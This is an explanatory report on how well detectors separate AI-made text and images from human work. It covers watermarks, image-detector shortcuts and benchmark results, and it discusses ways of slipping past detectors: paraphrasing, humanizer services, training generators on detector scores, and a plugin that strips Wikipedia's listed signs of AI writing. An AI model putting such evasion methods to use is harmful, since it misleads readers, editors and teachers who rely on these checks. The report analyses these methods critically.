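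The guaranteed minimum for the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text is lower when a model imitates a particular author. The Decoder reports that Epoch AI gave each model five passages by an author in its test, and that the detector Pangram then missed 10% of the imitations. This result shows only that the TV is at least about 0.9. The imitations are probably harder to detect because a model given a short request falls back on its usual style, which covers a small part of what people might write. A model given an author's passages assigns more probability to texts the author could have written, so the two distributions overlap more.

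The minimum TV is lower still when AI rewrites a person's text. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) tested Pangram on scientific abstracts. Pangram wrongly flagged only one of 5,000 human abstracts, but labelled between 26.5% (social sciences) and 45.2% (health sciences) of the AI-rewritten ones as fully human. These rates imply a TV of at least about 0.73 and 0.55 respectively. The miss rate also depended strongly on which version of the model did the rewriting, so there is no single AI distribution either.

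These figures are minimums, so the true TV may be much higher. On AI-written mathematical proofs, Pangram 4's results imply a TV of at least about 0.36, but results from the specialised detector SnapJudge imply at least about 0.92. Most of Pangram's misses were therefore due to the detector's limitations, not to overlap between human and AI proofs. The same could be true of some of the misses on imitations and rewritten abstracts, but nobody has measured how close those distributions are.

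### Why a watermark escapes the argument

The theorems still apply to watermarked text, but a watermark lets the model's operator choose an output distribution far from that of human writing. Suppose a model has learned to write exactly as people do, so the total variation distance (TV) between its text and human text is 0 and no ordinary detector can do better than random guessing. The operator adds a green-list watermark strong enough that a 200-token text has about 130 green tokens instead of the 100 expected by chance. For anyone with the detection key, TV is then at least 0.97.

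The watermark achieves this result with a single text because its designers made the colours of successive tokens nearly independent. Each token therefore adds a small piece of evidence, much as each separate post does in Chakraborty and colleagues' argument.

Language models normally pick tokens with a pseudorandom number generator, whose output looks random but is fully determined by a starting number called the seed. Kirchenbauer and colleagues argued that this puts the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text close to 1 even without a watermark, because a given seed leads to one particular text that a person would almost never write. Sadasivan and colleagues replied that a detector without the seed could not find this difference in any feasible amount of computing time. Their AUROC limit therefore still holds in practice for ordinary AI text, with a negligible correction.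 When text is watermarked, a detector that has the key can find the difference.

A watermark offers less protection when somebody rewrites the text, because rewriting changes the text's distribution. If another model paraphrases a watermarked text just as a person would, the test can catch the paraphrases only by flagging people's own wording at the same rate. In experiments by Sadasivan and colleagues on passages of about 300 tokens, repeated machine paraphrasing cut the detection rate for one watermark from 99.3% to 9.7%, at a 1% false-positive rate. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) cites later work in which paraphrasing only diluted the watermark, so it could be detected again with enough text. A platform may have that much text from one account, but a teacher with one short essay usually won't.

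## Errors of image detectors

Image detectors make the same two kinds of error as text detectors, but their evidence is easier to damage. Copying a paragraph preserves every word, whereas posting, resizing or taking a screenshot of an image usually changes its data. Many image detectors rely on signals too faint to see, and these changes can erase the signals or leave patterns that resemble them.

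### What image detectors look for

Generative adversarial networks (GANs), an earlier type of image generator, build a picture by repeatedly enlarging a small grid of numbers. The enlarging leaves a faint repeating pattern that shows up in the image's frequency spectrum, which separates broad, gradual changes from fine, rapid ones. According to *Fake or JPEG?* (Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues, 2024), detectors that looked for this pattern were almost perfectly accurate, even on unfamiliar GANs.

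Those detectors did badly on images from diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step. These models leave traces too, but the traces vary more from one model to another. A detector can easily learn to recognise one diffusion model's images and still miss another's.

Some detectors look for signs of a real camera instead. Tiny differences between the light-sensitive elements of a camera's sensor leave a fixed noise pattern in its photographs, and generated images have no such pattern. *Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images* (2024) describes a detector that uses a statistical model of real photographs and flags images that fit the model poorly.

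Other detectors use learned features. They are trained classifiers like those for text, but built on a large vision model instead of a language model.

JPEG compression weakens many of the signals that image detectors use. It divides an image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and stores the finest detail in each block less precisely, and that detail contains much of the camera noise and many of the generator's traces. Resizing has a similar effect because it blends neighbouring pixels. A screenshot discards the original file's metadata and often resizes the image.

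Compression and resizing can also create false traces. Grommelt and colleagues cite research showing that both operations leave patterns in the frequency spectrum that closely resemble those of diffusion models. Diffusion models trained on JPEG files also produce images with JPEG-like patterns.

### When a detector learns the file format

Grommelt and colleagues examined six collections that researchers use to train and test image detectors. In all six, the AI images were saved as PNGs, a format that loses no detail, while all or most of the photographs had been compressed as JPEGs. A classifier could do well on such a collection by detecting JPEG compression.

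They tested this on GenImage, which combines photographs from a standard research collection with images from eight generators. They trained a common type of neural network on each generator's images and then compressed the AI images in the test set. At a JPEG quality setting of 95 out of 100 (very light compression), the network trained on images from the generator BigGAN classified every AI image as real.

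That result alone doesn't prove that the network had learned the file format, because compression might have destroyed the generator's traces. A second test therefore used uncompressed photographs of real faces, which contain no generator traces. The table shows how often a network trained on images from the generator Midjourney wrongly flagged these photographs.

| Format of the real photographs | False-positive rate |
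|---|---|
| PNG, uncompressed | 19.6% |
| JPEG, quality 95 | 5.2% |
| JPEG, quality 90 | 1.1% |
| JPEG, quality 80 | 0.05% |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 0% |

The photographs were the same in every row, so the network was using compression as a sign that an image is real. Such a detector will miss AI images that a platform has converted to JPEG and wrongly flag some photographs that have never been JPEGs, such as those a photographer exports directly from a camera's raw files.

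The networks also used image size as a shortcut. Each generator produced images of one size, while the photographs varied, and the networks made more mistakes on photographs close in size to the AI images they were trained on.

Grommelt and colleagues then removed the shortcuts and retrained the networks only on images with a JPEG quality of 96. Average accuracy rose from 54% to 67% on test images at quality 95, but only from 51% to 55% at quality 60. Guessing would give about 50%. The retrained networks were still 12 percentage points less accurate under heavy compression than under light compression, which suggests that heavy compression also destroys real evidence that an image is AI-generated.

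For three of the generators, the photographs and AI images were also matched in size. Average accuracy across all eight generators rose from 71.7% to 82.7%, even though the training set shrank from about 320,000 images to 75,000. Accuracy fell slightly on generators whose images were the same size as those in training, so the shortcut had probably inflated the earlier results.

*A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (2024) also deals with differences in subject matter between real and AI-made training images. Its detector, B-Free, learns from photographs and AI-made variants of the same photographs, so it cannot tell the two apart by what they show.

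### Tests on images from social media

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) includes 1,975 images that people had suspected of being fake in 2024. The images came from social media and from users of TrueMedia.org, a free detection site popular with journalists. All the images showed realistic faces; 767 were real and 1,208 were AI-generated or AI-manipulated.

| Detector | False-positive rate | Miss rate |
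|---|---|---|
| UFD (open) | 99% | 0.1% |
| DistilDIRE (open) | 83% | 13% |
| NPR (open) | 22% | 71% |
| Most accurate commercial detector | about 4% | 21% |
| Second most accurate commercial detector | about 1% | 29% |

The commercial false-positive rates are calculated from the published precision (the share of flags that were correct) and detection rates. The three open detectors had AUROCs between 0.94 and 0.99 on the collections their makers used, but only between 0.52 and 0.56 here, little better than guessing.

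The test may still have been too easy. When Chandra and colleagues could not trace an image to a reliable source, they labelled it fake if it had at least three visible signs of AI, such as waxy skin or merged fingers. They discarded images they could not classify, which probably included some of the most convincing fakes.

In October 2026, Yu, Zhang and colleagues published *WildAIGC-Bench*, a larger test of current systems. They collected 600 realistic images from news outlets, fact-checking sites and social posts, each with documented evidence that AI had made or altered it, and added 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. They tested ten conventional visual detectors and 14 multimodal language models, which can process images as well as text. Six of the language models were specialised in detecting fakes and eight were general-purpose.

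The table shows some of the results. The last column is the detection rate divided by the false-positive rate.

| System | Type | False-positive rate | Miss rate | A flag multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-Free | Visual | 3.1% | 63.7% | 12 |
| PE-518 | Visual | 1.7% | 77.2% | 13 |
| PGC | Visual | 14.6% | 84.5% | 1.1 |
| FakeVLM | Specialised | 49.5% | 33.5% | 1.3 |
| UniGenDet | Specialised | 9.6% | 55.0% | 5 |
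| GPT-5.6 Sol | General-purpose | 1.7% | 59.5% | 24 |
| Kimi K3 | General-purpose | 3.1% | 42.7% | 18 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | General-purpose | 1.6% | 40.0% | 38 |

On average, the visual detectors missed 72% of the AI images and wrongly flagged 12% of the photographs. The general-purpose models missed 48% and wrongly flagged 6%. A "real" result from any of these systems is therefore weak evidence that an image is a photograph, but a flag from the best of them is fairly strong evidence that it is AI-generated.

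Yu and colleagues used a threshold of 0.5 for every visual detector, which may not suit all of them. But each visual detector's AUROC, which does not depend on the threshold, was also 7 to 45 points lower on the new collection than its average on eight older ones. PE-518, Yu and colleagues' own detector, averaged 95% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on AI images and on real ones) on the older collections and 61% on the new one. B-Free, designed to avoid shortcuts, fell from 87% to 67%.

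General-purpose models can use knowledge of events as well as visual traces. Kimi K3 correctly rejected an image of the Hollywood sign on fire partly because the sign had survived the fire. Text around the image also helped these models. When Yu and colleagues cropped 126 images out of the posts or collages that contained them, the general-purpose models' detection rate fell by about 13 points on average, while the visual detectors' rate rose by 5. The general-purpose models' rate fell most where cropping removed both a visible AI label and a caption.

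The models' training data may also have included some of these images or fact-checks of them. In the other direction, the collection includes only documented fakes. The photographs came from just 34 websites, and most had professional credits or archival records, so the false-positive rates may not apply to ordinary phone pictures. The test excludes commercial detectors.

Detectors can also be less accurate on images from newer generators. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) reports that B-Free's published version was 98.9% accurate on images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, a 2022 model, but only 60.2% accurate on images from OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 and 72.1% on those from GPT-Image-2. None of the twelve detectors in the comparison, including six that the researchers had retrained, exceeded 78% on either OpenAI model. These figures count both false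 positives and misses as errors.

A platform can partly compensate for an inaccurate detector by judging accounts instead of single images. *Detecting AI-Generated Content on Social Media with Multi-modal Language Models* (2026) describes a detector with 86.0% accuracy on a public test collection of realistic images. A social media platform ran it on millions of posts a day, added up the results for each creator, and showed some users less content from creators with a lot of flagged content. The platform reported small gains in views and user sessions, but these don't measure how many creators it demoted by mistake.

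### Photographs that are partly AI

Many photographs involve some AI before anybody edits them. GIJN, a network for investigative journalists, notes that iPhone features such as Night mode and Deep Fusion use AI to improve pictures. Photographers may then use AI tools to remove a blemish or fill in a background. Whether the result counts as AI-generated depends on the definition, as it does for AI-edited text.

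In May 2026, Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez tested five commercial AI image detectors for NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources (*Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*). They used 15 genuine photographs related to the Iran war and two AI-edited versions of each. One version improved the lighting and blurred the background, and the other changed the photograph's meaning, for example by adding a missile.

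| Tool | Genuine photographs flagged | Retouched versions flagged | Versions with changed meaning missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScamAI | 6 of 15 | 14 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| ZeroGPT | 3 of 15 | 12 of 15 | 1 of 15 |
| AI or Not | 1 of 15 | 13 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Hive | 0 of 15 | 4 of 15 | 4 or 6 of 15 |
| Sightengine | 0 of 15 | 4 of 15 | 10 of 15 |

NewsGuard gives two figures for Hive that don't match. The two tools that flagged no genuine photographs also missed the most images whose meaning had been changed. Sightengine's founder said its basic model looks for images that are wholly AI-generated or heavily edited. ScamAI's co-founder said its model classifies any photograph with an AI filter as manipulated. The companies chose different definitions, and a user who sees only a percentage cannot tell which one applies.

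The rates are very uncertain because the test used only 15 photographs. Even a tool that flagged none of them could wrongly flag up to 18% of similar photographs. But ScamAI's six errors are enough to show a serious problem with photographs of this kind. At the measured rates, its flag would only double the odds that a war photograph had been altered in a way that changed its meaning. ZeroGPT's chief executive said that resizing and compression can cause false flags, as can the unusual lighting, high contrast and blur common in pictures from conflict zones.

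Small edits are especially hard to detect because most of the pixels remain genuine. Yu and colleagues had the original photographs for 20 altered images and tested 24 systems on both versions. For 17 of the 20 pairs, most systems classified both versions as real. In one pair, somebody had removed two parked vehicles to make it look as though a fire hazard was gone, and no system classified both versions correctly.

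### Meta's "Made with AI" label

In May 2024, Meta began to put a "Made with AI" label on images on Facebook and Instagram. Photographers soon found it on real photographs. PetaPixel's *Instagram’s ‘Made With AI’ Tag is Inaccurate, Misleading, and Needs to Go* (2024) describes how Instagram labelled the work of Eric Paré, who makes pictures by moving lights during a long exposure, even though he had also posted a photograph of the image on the back of his camera. The Verge's *Instagram’s ‘Made with AI’ label swapped out for ‘AI info’* reports that Pete Souza, a former White House photographer, found the label on a picture of a basketball game that he had taken on film 40 years earlier. Souza suspected that Adobe's cropping tool had triggered it.

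Meta had relied on "industry standard" signals that editing software can attach to an image to decide which images to label as made by AI. Engadget's *Meta changes its labels for AI-generated images after complaints from photographers* reports that PetaPixel found that using Photoshop's generative fill on a "tiny speck" was enough to trigger the label. The signal was correct, since AI had edited the picture, but the label wrongly told viewers that AI had made it.

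In July 2024, Meta changed the label to "AI info", which users could click for an explanation. Meta's own account, *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback* (Partnership on AI), says the new wording covers content that people made or edited with AI tools. The change made the label more accurate but less informative, because it no longer distinguished a retouched photograph from an invented scene. Meta also said it was working with other companies to improve the signals.

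In September 2026, gen-ai.news' *Instagram’s AI detection is a mess (again)* (2026) reported that Instagram's label, by then "AI Content", was still appearing on photographs after users had removed the background in the design program Canva. Some AI-generated images had no label.

### Genuine news images that people called fake

On 28 February 2026, US strikes hit a school in Minab, Iran. Iranian authorities reported about 170 deaths, including at least 110 schoolchildren. Days later, Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small, freshly dug graves. Some opposition accounts in the Iranian diaspora immediately called it AI-generated, but later verification showed it was authentic, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

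When asked about the photograph, Google's Gemini chatbot wrongly answered that it showed a burial site in Turkey after the 2023 earthquake. Mistaking the place and date is a different error from a detector's false positive, but it gave people who already distrusted the photograph an apparently independent reason to reject it.

A detector contributed more directly to a dispute over a video from the same war. The Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, posted a clip of himself in a café to counter rumours that an Iranian missile had killed or maimed him. Blachez and colleagues report that social media users then shared a result from Hive that gave a 96.9% probability that the video was AI-generated, and cited it as proof that he was dead. The precise figure made the existing rumour look like a technical finding. Comparison with other pictures of the café confirmed that the video was real,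 though somebody had apparently applied a filter or light edit that slightly blurred the background.

### How image detection compares with text detection

Images are in some ways easier to check than text. One image can hold much more evidence, since a picture 1,024 pixels square contains over a million pixels, while a student essay may have only a few hundred words. PE-518 reached a balanced accuracy of 99.8% on clean files directly from generators in one older collection. Investigators can also look for the original photograph or for other pictures of the same event. A suspicious essay rarely has an equivalent, unless the writer kept drafts.

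The extra space also helps with watermarks. In July 2026, the fact-checking site Snopes used SynthID, Google's invisible watermark, to show that a picture of Senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed was AI-generated. The watermark had survived screenshots on several platforms, according to The Next Web's *Google's SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*.

Some image watermarks are less robust. Reuters found that Meta's detector missed 55% of Meta's own AI images after cropping, according to OECD's *Meta's AI Image Detector Fails to Identify Cropped AI-Generated Images* (2026). The News International's *Meta AI detector fails to spot its own cropped images* (2026) notes that Meta had advertised that its watermark would survive cropping.

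The software around a watermark test can also introduce errors. Google lets people check for SynthID by asking Gemini. Schenk (2026) found in *Warning* that Gemini could mix up results for different files in the same chat, which caused both false positives and misses. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, reported in October that Google's detector had called five images from politicians "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them denied it. The images may still have been edited with Google's AI, since SynthID results cover edited pictures as well as wholly generated ones. Google updated the tool after the investigation.

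Images are harder to classify than text in other respects. Platforms compress and resize them, so a detector may receive a damaged copy even if nobody has tried to evade detection. Cameras apply AI to genuine photographs, whereas a person can still write a text without any. Editing a small part of a picture can reverse its meaning while preserving almost all of the evidence of a real camera.

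## Using a detector to guide what is generated

Most of the tests so far measured detectors on content that nobody had adapted to evade them. But anyone who can score outputs with a detector can use the scores to help AI content pass as human, either by keeping the outputs rated most likely to be human or by training a generator to produce more like them.

### Generative adversarial networks

GANs, the earlier type of image generator, are designed to use a detector during training. In *Generative Adversarial Nets*, Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) trained two neural networks together. The generator turns random numbers into images. The discriminator, which is the detector, receives both real and generated images and estimates the probability that each one is real. The discriminator learns to separate the current fakes from the real images, then the generator changes so that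 the discriminator rates its images as more likely to be real, and the cycle repeats. Goodfellow and colleagues compare the two networks to counterfeiters and police, who force each other to improve until nobody can tell fake money from genuine.

They also worked out the best possible discriminator. Suppose that half of all items come from people and half from a machine, and that the two sources produce a particular item x with probabilities p_human and p_machine. If the discriminator gives x a probability D of being human-made, x contributes this much to its training score:

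p_human × log D + p_machine × log(1 − D)

The first term rewards a high D when the item is human-made, and the second rewards a low D when it is machine-made. The sum is largest where its slope is zero, which happens when p_human/D = p_machine/(1 − D). Solving for D gives

D(x) = p_human / (p_human + p_machine)

If the generator produces every item exactly as often as people do, the two probabilities are equal and D is 1/2 for every item. The discriminator can then only guess, because the total variation distance is 0. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that the generator reaches its best possible result when, and only when, it matches people's frequencies in this way.

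Fooling one fixed detector is a much easier goal than matching human output. The earlier example with three possible texts shows the difference:

| Text | Probability from a person | Probability from the AI | Best D | AI's probability after adapting | Best D after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.83 | 1 | 0.33 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |

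If the detector never changes, the AI gets the highest score by writing only text A, which the detector rates as 83% likely to be human. But people write A only half the time, so the AI's output becomes easier to detect even though it beats the old detector. The total variation distance between human and AI text rises from 0.4 to 0.5, and a detector retrained on the new output rates A as 33% likely to be human. Goodfellow and colleagues warn of a similar failure in GANs, where a generator that trains for too long against an unchanged discriminator starts producing the same few outputs.

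The proof that a GAN's generator ends up matching the data assumes that the discriminator reaches its best form at every step and that training can adjust the generator's probabilities directly. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) notes that the proof does not apply to real training, which adjusts a network's weights instead. In practice, after years of training against discriminators, GANs still produced images with a repeating pattern that other detectors could find.

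### The reversal argument

The argument that a detector can end up helping the people it should catch has three premises:

1. Whoever generates the content can get the detector's score, or knows what it measures.
2. They can cheaply change the feature that it measures.
3. The change leaves intact whatever the reader objects to.

If all three are true, content can pass the detector and be just as objectionable as before.

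The first premise is completely true of a published list of signs, and largely true of a public detector that returns a score to anyone who asks. *DAMAGE* (Masrour, Emi and Spero, 2025) reports that researchers have already used detector scores to train language models to avoid detection. The premise is false for a watermark if the operator keeps the detection key private and answers no queries.

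Whether the second premise holds depends on the feature. Punctuation is easy to change. *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human* (Franzen, 2026) describes a study by the marketing agency Graphite, which compared articles by ten models and by people on 9,974 matched topics. Claude Opus 5 used 2.92 em dashes per 1,000 words, and its successor, Opus 5.5, used 0.015. Graphite's chief AI officer, Gregory Druck, suspects that developers deliberately remove well-known signs, but the study cannot confirm this.

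Yet Graphite found 2,548 words, phrases and sentence patterns that Opus 5.5 used at least twice as often as people did, only slightly fewer than the 2,666 it found for Opus 5. Some patterns had become more common, such as "can help you", which Opus 5.5 wrote eight times as often as Opus 5. A trained classifier can combine many weak signs like these, so removing the best-known ones may hardly affect it.

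Whether the third premise holds depends on what the reader dislikes. The programmer Simon Willison, frustrated by articles full of chatbot clichés, had an AI model build a tool that highlights them (*LLM cliché highlighter*, 2026). A writer who uses such a tool to delete the clichés resolves Willison's complaint, but doesn't help a reader who worries about false claims or wants to know that a person did the writing. The argument is also weak against tests that check the thing the reader cares about. For example, the honest way to pass a check on whether a source supports a claim is to cite a source that does, which fixes the problem.

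### Wikipedia's guide and the plugin built from it

WikiProject AI Cleanup, a group of volunteer editors, has tracked AI-generated text on Wikipedia since late 2023, according to The Decoder. In August 2025 its members published a field guide called "Signs of AI writing". The guide illustrates, with real Wikipedia edits, habits such as inflating a subject's importance and crediting opinions to unnamed experts, and technical traces such as placeholder dates in citations.

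In January 2026 the entrepreneur Siqi Chen released an open-source plugin for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. According to Open Source For You's *Claude Plugin Turns Wikipedia’s AI Tells Into Evasion Tools*, it gives the model 24 patterns to avoid, taken from Wikipedia's guide to signs of AI writing. Tech Brew's *AI can write fast, but sounding human is harder* (2026) cites an Ars Technica report that the plugin uses the guide as an instruction manual. Chen said the plugin would update automatically whenever the guide did, so each sign the editors add also improves the plugin.

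The editors could hardly have kept the list secret, since any volunteer may need it. A model can rewrite a passage in seconds to avoid the listed signs, but a detector may still flag the result. Tech Brew ran the plugin on a passage of about 50 words that Claude had written. The reporter thought the new version still sounded unnatural, and GPTZero still rated it 100% AI. One short passage is weak evidence, but this is the result we would expect if GPTZero relies on features that the guide doesn't list.

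### Whether removing the signs improves the text

Wikipedia's *Signs of AI writing* attributes models' inflated descriptions to their tendency to produce statistically likely wording, which tends to replace rare, specific facts with generic praise. For example, "inventor of the first train-coupling device" might become "a revolutionary titan of industry". Deleting the praise makes the sentence plainer but doesn't restore the lost fact.

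*This plugin uses Wikipedia's AI-spotting guide*, a summary of a report by The Verge, includes two of the plugin's sample edits. One replaces "nestled within the breathtaking region" with "a town in the Gonder region", which is an improvement. The other replaces "Experts believe it plays a crucial role" with a statement credited to a 2019 survey. This is also an improvement if the writer has the survey, but otherwise the model has to find one or make one up. An invented survey is worse than unnamed experts, because any careful reader can see that "experts believe" has no support but would have to look for the survey to discover that it doesn't exist.

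The guide's editors describe the signs as hints of a problem and "not the problem itself", and warn that fixing only the signs "could just make detection harder". A version of Wikipedia's *Signs of AI writing* from before the plugin already said that polished AI text can lack the surface defects and still have the deeper problems. Unsupported citations are one of these, and a change of style can't fix them. In one of the guide's examples, a passage about political traditions cites a page of a real book by Barry Goldwater for a claim about Edmund Burke, but a search of the book for "Burke" finds nothing.

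Such citations are common in AI-written articles. Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, a report on 2025 by an organisation that supports student editors, looked at articles Pangram had flagged. In most of them, nearly every sentence with a citation failed verification, meaning the source didn't support it. Staff probably spent far more time cleaning up the articles than the editors had spent writing them. The flags were useful because they led staff to the bad citations. If somebody had disguised the articles well enough to avoid a flag, the citations would have been just as bad and staff would have had less reason to check them.

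So the third premise largely holds on Wikipedia, although readers do gain some plainer prose. It also holds for the site's rules. Since March 2026, English Wikipedia has banned using language models to write or rewrite articles, even if the result is disguised. The exceptions are copyediting one's own text and translating from another language's Wikipedia.

### Retraining, other detectors and the cost of disguise

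Detector makers reply that they can adapt too. Masrour and colleagues, who work for Pangram, studied 19 paraphrasing and rewriting tools. In their tests, the tools cut GPTZero's detection rate on AI-written academic text from 99.7% to about 60%, at a 5% false-positive rate. They then trained their own detector on data that included 0.68% rewritten text, and report that it caught the output of tools that were not represented in its training data. It also stayed fairly robust against a model they had trained to evade it.

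However, retraining a detector to catch disguised text can harm people who don't use disguising tools. When Masrour and colleagues included text from every tool in the training data, the detector wrongly flagged significantly more human writing. They kept the false-positive rate low by training only on text from the tools with the best output.

The protection may also be temporary. Pangram did well on rewritten text in 2025 but very badly in the 2026 test by Karr and colleagues, although that test used only one configuration of one rewriting service.

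Another reply is that a second detector may catch text that gets past the first. *Humanized but Still True?* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) tested this on 92 passages of prose from US federal agencies. AI models rewrote each passage in a stereotypical AI style, and four versions of an open model then rewrote those drafts to sound human. The table shows detection rates with each threshold set to flag 5% of the human originals. Jev is a general-purpose model that gives a probability for each possible answer to a question, here whether a person or an AI produced the text.

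| Detector | AI drafts detected | Disguised versions detected |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 73% | 57% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 8% | 20% |
| RoBERTa | 4% | 20% |
| Binoculars | 5% | 8% |
| RADAR | 4% | 5% |

Jev caught more than half of the disguised texts, while the other four detectors missed at least 80% of them. But those four had also missed nearly all the undisguised drafts, and they caught somewhat more of the texts after the rewriting, so the disguise doesn't explain their failure. A disguise that works against one detector can evidently make a text easier for another to flag. Jev is still far from reliable enough to use for judging anyone, since at a threshold of 0.5 it wrongly flagged 24% of the human originals.

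The test included no commercial detectors, and some ways of disguising AI text work against many of them at once. Wang and colleagues also used data from a public leaderboard that runs 11 commercial rewriting services on the same AI-written texts and scores the results with seven commercial detectors. On average, the detectors gave the most successful service's output a 96% probability of being human-written, compared with 13% for the least successful service's output.

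Disguising a text can also damage it. Wang and colleagues checked whether numbers, names and quoted passages survived the rewriting. Twenty of the leaderboard's texts for October 2026 contained at least one of these, and each service changed or dropped at least one in 35% to 65% of those texts. Many of the changes were harmless rewordings of sample phrases in quotation marks. If only numbers and names are counted, the services altered between 11% and 58% of the texts. These rates are rough because there were only 20 texts per service.

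Masrour and colleagues found that the rewriting tools damaged the prose, leaving invented references and phrases that made no sense. When they asked GPT-4o which version of a passage was more fluent, it chose the rewritten one 26% of the time for the best group of tools and 3% for the worst.

Evading detectors doesn't require this damage, though. The open model in Wang and colleagues' study kept at least 97% of the numbers and names in the federal texts. The commercial services that evaded detectors better tended to be less faithful to the original, but the correlation of −0.46 could easily be due to chance. The two services that evaded detectors least still altered about half of the texts.

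Poor quality is also a weak deterrent when it harms someone else. A person who only wants to get past a check may not care if disguising the text changes a date, but the reader ends up with a false date. The reader then has more to object to than before the text was disguised, which strengthens the reversal argument.

### Writers who change their own style

Published signs may also affect people who never try to pass off AI text as their own. *Human-LLM Coevolution* (Geng and Trotta, 2025) provides the best large-scale evidence of any change in habits, based on word counts from the abstracts of nearly 1.3 million papers posted to the arXiv archive between 2018 and 2024. In March and April 2024, other researchers named "delve", "intricate", "realm" and a few similar words as ones ChatGPT uses unusually often. These words had been spreading quickly, but they became less common from April. "Significant",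 which ChatGPT also uses unusually often, kept spreading, perhaps because it is too ordinary to arouse suspicion.

Another group of researchers attributed the decline to the release of a new model, GPT-4o, in May 2024. Geng and Trotta answer that the decline began too early for the release to have caused it. The timing favours their explanation, but word counts cannot show who dropped the words. Geng and Trotta think authors kept using AI and removed the telltale words. That would be disguise by AI users rather than self-protection by people who write unaided.

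Evidence about unaided writers is mostly anecdotal. Pal (2026) reports in *Writers are now deliberately making mistakes* that detectors are making writers rethink their vocabulary, sentence structure and punctuation. Druck told Franzen about a colleague who joked about adding imperfections on purpose, and about a speaker who stopped to explain that a person had typed the em dash on a slide. Graphite has not studied the behaviour systematically.

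The fear behind such changes is better documented. *Group-Differentiated Discourse on Generative AI in High School Education* (2026) found that 31.9% of students' posts in its Reddit sample discussed AI detectors, compared with 20.4% of teachers' posts. Many of these students had not been falsely accused but worried that they would be. That worry could lead them to change their writing style, but the study doesn't measure whether it did.

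In an experiment reported in *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), all participants could use a chatbot, but only some were told that their work would go through an AI scan. The two groups did not differ on any measure of behaviour or style. On a scale where 1 means an exact copy of the chatbot's text, the warned writers averaged 0.953 and the unwarned writers 0.978. Nearly everybody copied, so the experiment suggests that a warning alone doesn't stop people from using AI, but it cannot show how people who write for themselves react.

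Many people may instead be starting to write more like AI. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) cites an analysis of 4,820 student reports from 2016 to 2025, in which vocabulary and formality shifted after ChatGPT appeared. When GPT rewrote the older reports, several of the same shifts appeared. Some of the students were presumably using AI, so this analysis also doesn't show how unaided writing has changed.

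Writers who do adapt may be avoiding signs that are no longer good evidence of AI use. *Why is AI obsessed with the em dash?* (Drucker, 2026) describes how, in May 2026, social media users accused Nike of using AI because of an em dash in a post about the tennis player Jannik Sinner. By September, Graphite's figures showed that both Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used em dashes less often than human writers. If a text could only have come from a person or one of those two models, an em dash would be slight evidence that a person wrote it.

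## What hiding a detection method protects

The argument for hiding a detection method rests on three claims, each true of some people and some detectors and false of others. The first is that people who know how a detector works will change their text to suit it. Wikipedia's guide to AI writing, for example, ended up as a list of habits for a plugin to remove. The second is that the detector then stops separating AI text from human text. The third is that if the method stays hidden, nobody can learn what to change, so the detector keeps working.

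### When adapting to a known rule pays

Strategic classification is the mathematical study of classifiers whose subjects change their behaviour to get a better verdict. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) set out the standard model. Its opening example is a school that selects pupils partly by the number of books in their parents' home, because that number predicts success. Parents who hear of the rule can buy books that nobody reads, and the number stops predicting success. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being useful when people make it their goal.

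The model is a game in which the classifier's owner moves first:

1. The owner publishes a rule.
2. Each person sees the rule and may change their features, at a cost.
3. The owner scores a point for each person whom the rule classifies correctly, judged by what that person was before the change.

A favourable verdict is worth 1 to the person and an unfavourable one −1, so changing an unfavourable verdict to a favourable one is worth 2. People therefore make whichever change gets them accepted with the smallest loss to themselves, if that loss is less than 2, and otherwise change nothing.

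A published detection rule can still work after writers adapt to it if the owner plans for the adaptation. Suppose a detector flags texts that score above 50 and every writer can lower their score by up to 5 points. If the owner publishes that limit, texts that started between 50 and 55 will escape. If the owner publishes a limit of 45 instead, only texts that started at 50 or below can avoid a flag. The detector is then as accurate as it was before anyone adapted, but honest writers who started between 45 and 50 have to alter their text to avoid being flagged. The plan fails if AI users can lower their scores much further than honest writers can, because any limit strict enough to catch the AI users would also catch many honest writers.

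Hardt and colleagues proved that an owner can efficiently find a nearly optimal rule when the difficulty of a change depends in a simple way on the starting point and the end point. Without that condition, even getting close to the best rule is computationally intractable. They also tried their method on spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, where it beat a standard classifier even when spammers adapted only a little. Spam is a favourable case because a spammer who deletes the link to malware defeats the purpose of the message, whereas a student can disguise an AI-written essay and still hand it in.

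In this work, Hardt and colleagues aimed to do without secrecy, but they allowed that the analysis might show it to be necessary in some cases.

### Whether a hidden rule stays hidden

They also warned that secrecy is not a robust solution, because information about a classifier may leak and outsiders can often learn it from the verdicts. For example, the formula for Germany's SCHUFA credit score is secret, so campaigners collected people's scores through a data donation platform and tried to reconstruct it. An outsider studying a public detector can collect as many verdicts as the service allows, without needing donations. A detector that one journal runs privately, without telling authors the results, reveals far less. But if the journal rejects a paper because of a flag, it will usually have to tell the author why.

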